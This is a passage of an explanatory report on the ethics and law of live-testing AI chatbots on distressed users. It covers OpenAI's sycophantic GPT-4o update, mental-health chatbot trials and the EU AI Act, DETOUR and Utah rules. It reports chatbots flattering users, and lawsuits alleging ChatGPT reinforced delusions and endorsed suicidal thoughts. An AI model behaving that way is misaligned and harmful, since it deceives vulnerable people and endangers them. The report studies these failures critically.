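The April 2025 update is a weak example for this argument, however. Expert testers noticed the problem before release, and OpenAI could have built a sycophancy test without involving any users. The live test did not reveal the harm and gave the company false reassurance. OpenAI changed its mind only after users of the full release complained loudly, for instance that ChatGPT had seen potential in a "soggy cereal cafe". The case for live testing is good when a company has already run the tests that don't involve users, measures harm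 as well as approval, and will stop if the results are bad. OpenAI met only the last of these conditions, and only after the full release.

### What OpenAI changed in its release tests

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said testers' judgment alone could be enough to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good. This addresses what went wrong with HH. The company also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

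In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Suicide and self-harm were already among them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that it built the new tests around difficult cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the scores say little about typical conversations. They do show how much models can differ:

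| Test of difficult conversations | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The percentages are the share of replies that met OpenAI's definitions of desirable behavior. The company wrote those definitions, trained the model to follow them and then used software to grade it, so some of the improvement may reflect how well the model learned OpenAI's rules. Clinicians who compared replies found a smaller but still large improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of any such score.

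OpenAI had already released the August version to hundreds of millions of people when it scored 27% on a test that did not exist before the release.

None of these changes requires OpenAI to get users' consent for an ordinary A/B test. The closest is an opt-in "alpha" phase, which OpenAI plans to use in some cases before launch. This would improve consent, but the volunteers are likely to be software enthusiasts. They may be at lower risk than the users OpenAI most needs to worry about, and testing on them may reveal less about how a model affects those users.

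The pressure to raise usage continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company with that goal can still block harmful releases, but its staff will need a lot of independence.

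### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on some adults in the United States with free accounts or its cheapest subscription. It said that the ads would be clearly labeled, would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would not appear near conversations about sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. People with free accounts could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

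OpenAI was more open about this test than about HH. It announced the ads in advance, and anyone who saw one knew it. But people who depended on free access could refuse the ads only by giving up part of the service. The Common Rule's consent requirements are meant to prevent that kind of pressure.

Excluding mental health topics also works only if software recognises them. A person in a manic episode may not mention their mood, but may ask about starting three companies and buying a sports car, which would make them look like an ideal customer. If OpenAI measures the trial by clicks, sales and continued use, it will miss harm to users as it did in April 2025, because a disastrous purchase would count as a success. To find out whether ads exploit people in this state, it would have to look separately at what happens to users who show signs of mania, including in their other conversations.

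### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

By late 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits over alleged harm to users. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve of them so one judge could handle their shared issues. In Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs' lawyers say the suits arise from GPT-4o. They allege that OpenAI released the model without reasonable safety testing and designed it to foster psychological dependency through features such as sycophancy, humanlike displays of empathy and a memory that stored intimate details. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the claims include allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

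These are allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. Most also cover a much longer period than the few days when HH was available. Adam Raine, for instance, died two weeks before its release.

By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of them can be about GPT-4o, because the newest concerns conversations about suicide that 15-year-old Mathias Habib allegedly had in March and April 2026, after OpenAI had removed that model from ordinary accounts.

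A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, OpenAI could be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had been careful. If it is a service, as the company argues, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which require showing that OpenAI did not take reasonable care. The testers' doubts about HH would matter more to negligence claims. In a separate federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, a judge let the suit continue in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

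Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has sued too. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not, and they also cite releases rushed out with too little testing. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. None of these cases depends on showing that OpenAI needed consent for its A/B tests, so even a complete victory for the plaintiffs might not settle whether it did.

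### Taking a model away from people attached to it

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and felt they had lost a friend. The company brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. In February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, it removed the model from ordinary accounts and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% is likely to be hundreds of thousands of people.

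Withdrawing a model is also an intervention, and for some users it may be a bigger one than any update. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users were showing signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in late 2025, which implies over a million people a week. Some had presumably come to rely on GPT-4o while bereaved or depressed, and losing it could have hurt them even if using it had also been bad for them.

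The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers and sponsors to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep getting a treatment they still need afterwards if the trial finds it beneficial and reasonably safe. They must explain these arrangements when they ask for consent. Under the Common Rule, a consent form should, where appropriate, describe how a person's participation can end in an orderly way.

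Neither document binds OpenAI or would have required it to keep GPT-4o. Nobody has shown that the model was reasonably safe for the people most attached to it, and the lawsuits allege it was not. But a treatment that is too risky to continue can also be risky to stop suddenly. A doctor taking a patient off a sedative after a year usually lowers the dose gradually and monitors the patient.

OpenAI could have done something similar by giving several months' notice, helping people save conversations that mattered to them, and offering human support to those who seemed most distressed. It could also have removed the model from randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart and compared how they coped. This would have been an experiment on vulnerable people, but a fairly defensible one, because everyone was going to lose the model anyway and the results could have helped the later groups. However,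 the last groups would have kept a possibly dangerous model for longer, so OpenAI would have needed to watch them closely and be ready to remove it earlier than planned.

Withdrawing HH that slowly would have been wrong. It had been available to everyone for only a few days, so few people could have grown attached to it, and each extra day would have exposed hundreds of millions of users to a fault OpenAI already knew about.

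## Trials of generative chatbots run with consent

Several teams have tested generative chatbots on consenting people with depression, anxiety or eating problems. OpenAI has also run a trial with paid volunteers and an outside review board, though it ran no such trial for the GPT-4o update. Obtaining consent was feasible in all of these studies, but most excluded the people at greatest risk.

### Therabot

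Therabot is a generative chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College trained on therapy-style conversations. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use the app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted people to use it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

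The Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. Participants agreed to try the chatbot and to let researchers read what they wrote to it. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. If Therabot detected signs of suicidal thinking, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

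Staff in Dartmouth's Therabot trial stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Screening had therefore not removed the risk. About 101 people used the app and sent an average of 260 messages each. If Therabot answered every message once, the 13 bad replies made up 0.025% of the roughly 52,500 messages exchanged. That is a quarter of the rate that NEDA's chief executive gave for Tessa, though the two counts used different definitions. But if each bad reply went to a different person, 13% of Therabot's users received one. Staff were reading the conversations and could contact those people.

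At ten seconds a message, reading 52,500 messages takes about 145 hours. This kind of supervision is manageable for a university trial but not for a service with millions of users.

Therabot appeared to have large benefits. After four weeks, average scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.1 points among people with depression who used Therabot and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. Across the three conditions, the differences between the groups ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in Tessa's trial. The 51% average fall in depression symptoms that Dartmouth's announcement emphasised includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot. At four weeks, the waiting-list group's average improvement was more than 40% as large as the Therabot group's.

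Even the difference between the groups may overstate Therabot's benefit. People who get a new app expect to feel better, and daily prompts and attention can help regardless of the app's content. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing and may put off looking for other help. Heinz and colleagues called for a comparison with an active alternative, and later trials suggest that the choice of comparison matters a great deal.

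### Woebot's generative version

Woebot Health, a company in San Francisco, already had a rule-based chatbot when it tried adding a language model. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week trial that randomly assigned 81 adults to the generative version and 79 to the rule-based one. This comparison isolates the effect of the language model much better than a waiting list would. WCG, a commercial IRB, approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent. Woebot Health excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or was having suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

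Participants agreed to the test without knowing which version they would get. Afterwards, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group correctly guessed which version they had used, so people evidently could not tell the two apart. Koko could have used this kind of concealment with volunteers.

No participant communicated directly with the language model. Each message went through several steps:

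1. Software checked it for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, it did not pass the message to the language model and offered the user a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier redirected messages that were off topic, including attempts to override the chatbot's instructions.
3. The model wrote a reply under written rules, such as not diagnosing and not giving medical advice.
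4. Further software checked the reply's format and looked for banned words and harmful content before the user saw it.

Before the trial, staff tested these safeguards by posing as 42 invented users. Afterwards, two team members read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules, though they disliked four. Three were replies in Spanish to someone who had written a little Spanish, and the other told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories." The 100% success rate depends on the company's definition of failure, which did not cover this last reply even though it was a poor thing to tell someone with a drinking problem.

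There were no serious adverse events, but with so few people this is weak evidence of safety. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* people suffers a harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 3/81, or 3.7%. A chatbot that seriously harmed one user in 50 could easily have caused no serious harm in a trial this small. Users were about equally satisfied with both versions, although the generative one summarised their problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the other.

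Woebot Health paid for the trial, employed all 15 authors and kept the data confidential. An outside research firm recruited and randomised the participants, but the company's staff decided which of the chatbot's replies were acceptable. Readers have to trust the staff's judgement on this, the most important point, because nobody else can reread the transcripts.

### OpenAI and MIT's study of loneliness

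*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether using ChatGPT changes how lonely and dependent people feel. Of the 2,539 American adults who enrolled, 981 completed the study. Participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, each combining one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant liked).

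WCG approved this study too. Participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their conversations and individual data, and OpenAI removed identifying details before giving the conversations to MIT. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support. The team checked daily for extreme use and found none. Each participant who finished received $100, for a total of about $98,000.

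The differences between versions were small. The table shows how each voice compared with text after the researchers adjusted for time spent using ChatGPT:

| Version | Average minutes a day | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | | |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 0.04 lower | 0.07 lower |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 0.03 lower | 0.11 lower |

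Adjusting for time spent is a problem because the version people were assigned affected how long they used it, so comparing people who spent equal time on different versions partly undoes the randomisation. Voice also looked less beneficial among people who used it for longer.

On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The heaviest users did worse on all four measures, but nobody had assigned them to use ChatGPT heavily, so heavy use may not have been the cause. The researchers also analysed only people who finished, so the results would miss anyone who dropped out because the chatbot was making them miserable.

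Alongside the trial, OpenAI ran software over more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or affection (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for up to three months and received 4,076 responses to a voluntary survey. No person read the conversations for this analysis, and the software stored only its classifications, linked to internal account identifiers.

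Unlike the trial's participants, the users whose conversations the software classified had not joined a study. Phang and colleagues list the need for informed consent as a drawback of trials but not of platform analysis. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently, since OpenAI did not change what these users received, although its software did search their private conversations.

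The platform data showed that a small number of people account for most emotional use of ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT had affected them. The trial could test the effects of different versions, but it had very few intense users, and its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. If OpenAI's later estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning applied to the trial, only one or two of its 981 participants would have shown them in a given week. Consent also helped the research, because it let the researchers examine what the trial's participants had said much more closely.

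Phang and colleagues also wrote that users should be informed of, and opt in to, any experiments on emotional well-being. Their paper is dated April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's A/B test of that update does not appear to have met this standard. Measuring preferences and usage rather than well-being would be a weak reason to exempt the test, because the update changed how ChatGPT responded to people's doubts and anger, and because a company could then avoid its own researchers' standard by not measuring the harm.

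### Trials published in 2026

Limbic, a British company, ran the most informative of the newer trials, with approval from University College London's research ethics committee. The trial, reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), recruited 540 adults in the United States with symptoms of anxiety or depression. It randomly assigned 322 to a generative chatbot app and 218 to a digital workbook with the same exercises. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. But anxiety and depression improved about equally in both groups, and adverse events did not differ.

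If Limbic had used a waiting list as the control, it might well have reported that its chatbot relieved depression. The trial also gives reason for caution about the measures OpenAI used for GPT-4o, because nearly four times the engagement brought no overall advantage in symptoms.

Spring Health, an American mental health company, started with a smaller trial. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested an early prototype on 125 adults for two weeks each, with approval from Pearl IRB, an independent board. They enrolled people in three successive cohorts so they could improve the chatbot between cohorts. For example, after people in the first cohort asked for more guidance on session length, the team added timed sessions, which later participants sometimes found frustrating.

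Software checked Spring Health's conversations in real time for possible danger, and a clinician reviewed every alert within two hours. Ten participants triggered an alert, and none needed a phone call. Several had mentioned death while discussing something else, such as a panic attack or the loss of a loved one. The team had deliberately made the software oversensitive, which is sensible with a prototype, but the number of real dangers it missed can't be determined from ten false alarms.

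Depression and anxiety scores each fell by about 1.3 points, with larger falls among people who started out worse. The study had no control group, and people who join a study when they feel especially bad tend to improve anyway, so Graupensperger and colleagues are right to treat these changes as exploratory.

The largest of these trials lasted 12 weeks and randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, human-led group therapy or a waiting list (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*). Software flagged messages that suggested acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them. Anxiety fell by 0.9 points in the Kai group but rose by 1.2 points in both other groups. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan,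 2026) reports that this was a period of national stress.

Group therapy oddly did no better than a waiting list for anxiety, so beating group therapy may not mean much. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. Dolan mentions that students who used the chatbot became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, a result that deserves more attention. This may be harmless for someone with mild worries, but it could be dangerous for someone who is getting worse.

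It is still unclear whether a specialised therapy chatbot is better than ChatGPT. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with assessments alone, with no significant difference between them. But Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, found their specialised chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days.

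### Are these trials too slow?

Developers can fairly object that they replace their models every few months, while a trial takes a year or two to reach a journal:

| Trial | Start | Publication | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | October 2023 | May 2025 | 19 months |
| Therabot | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 months |
| Limbic | June 2024 | January 2026 | 19 months |
| Spring Health | September 2025 | 2026 | 15 months at most |

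(The start date of Therabot's trial comes from the US National Library of Medicine's record.) Woebot's trial used text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had retired by the time the paper appeared. Tessa's upgrade showed that results for one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next.

But asking for consent caused very little of this delay. Woebot Health enrolled all 160 people in just over three weeks, and each took part for two weeks. The company submitted its paper about eleven months later, and the journal published it seven months after that. Limbic began its trial four weeks after the ethics committee approved it and finished six weeks later. A company that runs a trial can act on the results long before they are published.

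A developer could therefore run a short trial with consenting volunteers before each major release. It could keep a pool of people who have already agreed to be invited, reuse the same safety checks and ask its review board to approve the general procedure in advance. Spring Health completed three cohorts and two rounds of changes in about three months. These trials would delay some releases by several weeks, which seems reasonable when the users include people in distress. Short trials would miss harms that take many months to develop, so the company would also have to follow some volunteers for longer.

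Recruitment can be a more serious obstacle. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for therapy in London's public health service. The researchers screened 2,161 patients and invited 625, of whom 99 consented. They randomised 76 and lost 30 of them before the trial ended. Recruiting through paid online panels is much faster, but people who sign up for paid studies may differ from people who look for help in the middle of the night.

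### How many people it takes to find a rare harm

The objection that trials are too small is stronger. Take the crisis app from the first section, whose new model doubles the rate of a serious harm from one user in 1,000 to two. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500.

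The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rest of the formula compares how much the results vary by chance with the size of the difference. The trial would need 47,000 people in total, the same number as 224 trials the size of Therabot's. If one in 1,000 chatbot users were harmed, a trial with only 106 users would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one case.

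University laboratories are unlikely to recruit 47,000 people in distress, but a very large company might. If OpenAI invited a million suitable users and 5% agreed, it would have 50,000 volunteers. For everyone else, the practical option is to measure something more common that tends to come before the harm.

Dangerous replies are the obvious thing to measure. If 13% of users receive at least one reply that staff have to correct, as in Therabot's trial, and a new model doubles this to 26%, the same formula gives about 140 people per group. A trial of that size is feasible if someone reads the conversations, or at least a random sample and those that software flags. Counting dangerous replies is still far more useful than counting thumbs-up ratings, although a dangerous reply does not always hurt anyone and a chatbot can do harm through months of reassuring replies that each look fine.

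### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group and moves on to a larger one only if the results are acceptable. A stopping rule sets in advance which results will stop the test. Woebot's safety plan had guidelines for stopping after a serious event related to the study, which suits a trial of 160 people. In a larger test, some serious events will happen by chance, so the team needs to specify how many will stop the test.

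Suppose the crisis app's old model is known to be followed by serious harm in one user per 1,000. The company tries the new model on 1,000 volunteers and then on 10,000 more, and pauses as soon as the cases in a stage reach a set limit:

| Volunteers | Cases expected if the new model is equally safe | Pause at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of pausing if harm has doubled | Chance of pausing if harm is ten times as common |
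|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 cases | 2% | 14% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 17 cases | 3% | 78% | Almost 100% |

The small stage would almost certainly detect a disaster before 10,000 more people were exposed to it, but it would usually miss a doubling. The larger stage would probably detect the doubling, with far fewer people than the randomised trial needs.

The saving depends on knowing the old rate accurately, learning of every case, and having volunteers who resemble the app's other users. If the volunteers are healthier, the limits will be too generous, and the company would do better to keep a randomised group on the old model.

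The team can check a running total of cases every day, because the total never goes down and the table already allows for repeated checks. But if the team compares two groups ten times and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% threshold, its chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. It therefore has to set a stricter threshold for each comparison beforehand.

### Who gets left out

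The Therabot, Woebot, Limbic and Spring Health trials all excluded people at some level of suicide risk. Spring Health had one of the strictest rules, excluding anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. Only 184 of the 3,406 people it screened were eligible, although many were ineligible for other reasons, such as living in the wrong state or having too few symptoms. A later study of Therabot for people with cannabis problems also excludes those with psychosis or a moderate to high risk of suicide, according to TrialX.

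These exclusions are reasonable for an early trial, but they limit what a company can conclude from it. If a company tests a chatbot on screened adults and then offers it to anyone with a phone, the first suicidal people to use it will do so without the trial's clinicians, alerts or consent form.

Staged release can narrow this gap if the later stages include people at higher risk. The ResourceBot study, in which adults with recent suicidal thoughts gave full informed consent, suggests that some of these people would join. A trial of a generative chatbot would need closer supervision than that study had, with clinicians reading conversations as they happen and ready to phone participants. It should start with people who already have a therapist. Until someone runs such a trial, a developer can honestly say that its chatbot did well with moderately distressed volunteers, but not that it is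 safe for people in crisis.

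## Laws written for live testing: the EU AI Act, the DETOUR bill and Utah's supervised pilots

US federal law seldom requires a private company to run a live test as carefully as the Therabot researchers did. Lawmakers have tried three ways of regulating the tests themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires informed consent before some tests of high-risk AI systems. The DETOUR bill, which the US Congress has not passed, would have required it for psychological experiments by the largest platforms. Utah temporarily relaxes its own rules for companies that accept state supervision. A small company that makes no medical claims for its crisis app could run an A/B test that none of these testing rules cover.

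### What Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act require

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on the makers of AI systems it classes as high-risk. A company that wants to test such a system on people before releasing it can join a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which public authorities supervise the testing of new products. Articles 60 and 61 cover testing outside a sandbox.

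Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company must write a plan for a live test, covering its aims, methods, participants, length and monitoring. The company sends the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The company must also register the test and have a base or a legal representative in the EU. The test can last up to six months, or up to a year if the company notifies the authority that it needs an extension.

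Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, the company must get informed consent from each person before they take part in a live test. It must explain the test's purpose, how it will run, how long the person will be in it, and how to have the system's outputs reversed or disregarded. It must also tell people that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Each participant gets a copy of the dated consent.

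*Article 61*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions "possible inconvenience" but, unlike the Common Rule, does not list risks, benefits or alternatives. The act's definition of informed consent probably fills this gap. It requires people to know "all aspects of the testing that are relevant to the subject's decision to participate" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 61*), and a risk of harm is obviously relevant.

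The act is stricter than the Common Rule in one respect, since nobody can waive consent just because a test is low-risk or asking is impracticable. The only exception, explained in the European Commission's *Recital 141*, is for law enforcement systems that the company could not test if it had to ask for consent.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* sets out the other safeguards. Qualified people must oversee the test, and participants who leave can have their personal data deleted. The company must report any serious incident to the authority and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test.

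Two of the safeguards fit a crisis chatbot badly:

- **Reversible outputs.** The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A bank can reverse a loan refusal, but nobody can make a suicidal person unread a message. Read strictly, this condition might rule out testing a crisis chatbot at all.
- **Vulnerable people.** The company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. Somebody with severe depression may count as disabled, but the healthy lawyer who is desperate at two in the morning probably does not.

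Article 60 does not create an ethics review either, though it leaves in place any review that other laws require. In some cases no other law requires one, so the only outsider to see the plan will be a product regulator, and the plan counts as approved if the regulator does not reply.

### Which chatbots the articles cover

Most companion and wellness chatbots fall outside Articles 60 and 61, which apply only to high-risk systems from two lists in the act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises one of them, Annex III, as covering AI used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex III does not include companionship or emotional support. A company would therefore need a testing plan for software that ranks job applicants, but not for a companion app used mainly by lonely teenagers.

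There are borderline exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended act, includes emotion recognition in Annex III but defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data. This could cover a voice companion that infers sadness from a user's voice, but not a chatbot that reads typed messages. Annex III also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, which might cover an app that decides which callers need an ambulance first.

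The other list, Annex I, consists of EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. Article 60 originally applied only to systems listed in Annex III. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to high-risk systems covered by most Annex I laws. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could therefore come under Article 60 if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. The separate EU rules on testing medical devices would still apply.

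Article 60 is also limited to tests that a company runs before it puts a system on the market. If a chatbot is already on sale, the company will probably argue that a new model is just an update. The article would then apply only if the change were large enough to make the chatbot legally a new system.

A chatbot outside both lists must still tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the 2026 changes did not postpone this duty, which took effect on 2 August. The duty does not extend to telling users that they are in a test.

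### When the articles apply

The testing rules in Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, their original start date. The July regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those covered by Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I.

This timetable is odd because the postponed part includes the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 60 does not yet cover any system. The counterarguments are that Article 60 refers directly to both annexes and that the EU could have postponed it too but did not. No court appears to have considered the question.

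For now, a company has less paperwork if it releases an Annex III system to everybody without testing it first. Until December 2027, it can release the system without meeting the main high-risk requirements, and the system generally stays exempt after that date if the company does not change the design significantly. Testing the system first would require a plan, approval and every participant's consent. In her defence of A/B testing, Meyer complained about companies skipping the test and releasing products to everybody.

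The alternative, a supervised sandbox, may not be available yet. The July regulation gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have one running.

### The DETOUR bill

The *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (DETOUR), a bill in the U.S. Congress, mainly targeted website designs that trick people into giving up their data. The version quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Chart 1 Federal Privacy Bills* (2023) would also have barred large online operators from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments "except with the informed consent of each user involved". An operator counted as large if it had more than 100 million authenticated users, according to BillTrack50.

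Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, first introduced the bill in 2019. It never got far:

| Bill | Introduced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| House, H.R. 8975 | 16 December 2020 | Died in committee |
| House, H.R. 6083 | 30 November 2021 | Died in committee |
| Senate, S. 3330 | 7 December 2021 | Died in committee |
| Senate, S. 2708 | 2023 | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |

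The DETOUR bill did not progress despite support from both parties. LegiScan's *US SB3330* (2021) lists two Democratic and two Republican senators as sponsors.

The House text (U.S. Congress, 2021) defined an experiment very broadly, to include mental phenomena inferred from behaviour, interactions between individuals and the activities of social groups. Facebook's news feed study would clearly have qualified. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update probably would have too, since the company gave different users different models and measured how they behaved.

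The DETOUR bill would have required consent even for a test of two headlines. If a platform had to ask for consent to hundreds of trivial tests, users would soon agree to everything without reading it, including the requests that mattered. A bill limited to experiments on emotions, health or other sensitive matters would have protected people better.

*DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC*, from the think tank American Action Forum, objected instead that the bill would massively extend the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to police companies, when it could have created a narrow new power over manipulation. This is a fair criticism of the ban on designs that impair "user autonomy", which a regulator could interpret very broadly. It is weaker against the rule on experiments, because a company can easily tell whether it has divided its users into groups, even if it may dispute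 whether the purpose was psychological.

The bill would also have required an independent review board to approve each experiment and review it periodically, but the company itself would have designated the board. In the 2021 text, the board's purpose was to protect users' welfare and privacy. By 2023, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *DETOUR Act*, its tasks included protecting users' autonomy and privacy and preventing manipulation. The word "welfare" had been removed, although welfare is the most important of these aims for someone at risk of suicide.

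The 2021 Senate text of the DETOUR bill would have given a company two business days to get proper consent if it found that it had obtained consent improperly. After that, the company would have had to delete the affected users' data or, if it could not, stop the experiment. This would have strongly deterred a company that wanted the results, but deleting the data would not have undone users' exposure to whatever the company was testing.

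The DETOUR bill would not have covered most of the other cases even if Congress had passed it. Koko and the companies behind Tessa were far too small. Reddit may have been large enough, but the bill covered only research by or for the platform itself, and the University of Zurich's researchers ran their experiment without Reddit's knowledge.

### Utah's agreement with ElizaChat

Utah's law addresses a different concern, that rules written before modern AI may block useful products. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets a state office sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. The agreement adjusts how a particular state rule applies to one product for a limited time. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign, and all other laws stay in force.

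The first agreement, announced in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, a Utah company that makes a chatbot for schools to offer to teenagers. Utah requires a licence to practise mental health therapy, and a chatbot that talks to unhappy teenagers could easily end up providing it. The rule still applies to ElizaChat, but according to TechBuzz News (2024), the state gave the company 30 days to correct any violation. The company must also connect the affected users with licensed therapists.

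The announcement said that ElizaChat would try the app on trusted testers first, including the state office, and then add users gradually. Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat*, the state's page on the pilot, describes the other safeguards:

- a phased release in school districts that choose to take part;
- parental consent and limits on what the chatbot will discuss;
- risk assessments built into the app, and immediate referral of high-risk cases to trusted adults;
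- clear statements to users about the use of AI and its limitations;
- regular reports to the state on performance, safety and outcomes.

These are much better protections than Tessa's users had after its trial. The 30-day period seems reasonable for a chatbot that once gives overly clinical advice about exam nerves, but it is a long time if the chatbot is mishandling conversations about self-harm. The announcement does not distinguish between the two cases.

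### Whether ElizaChat's users know they are in a pilot

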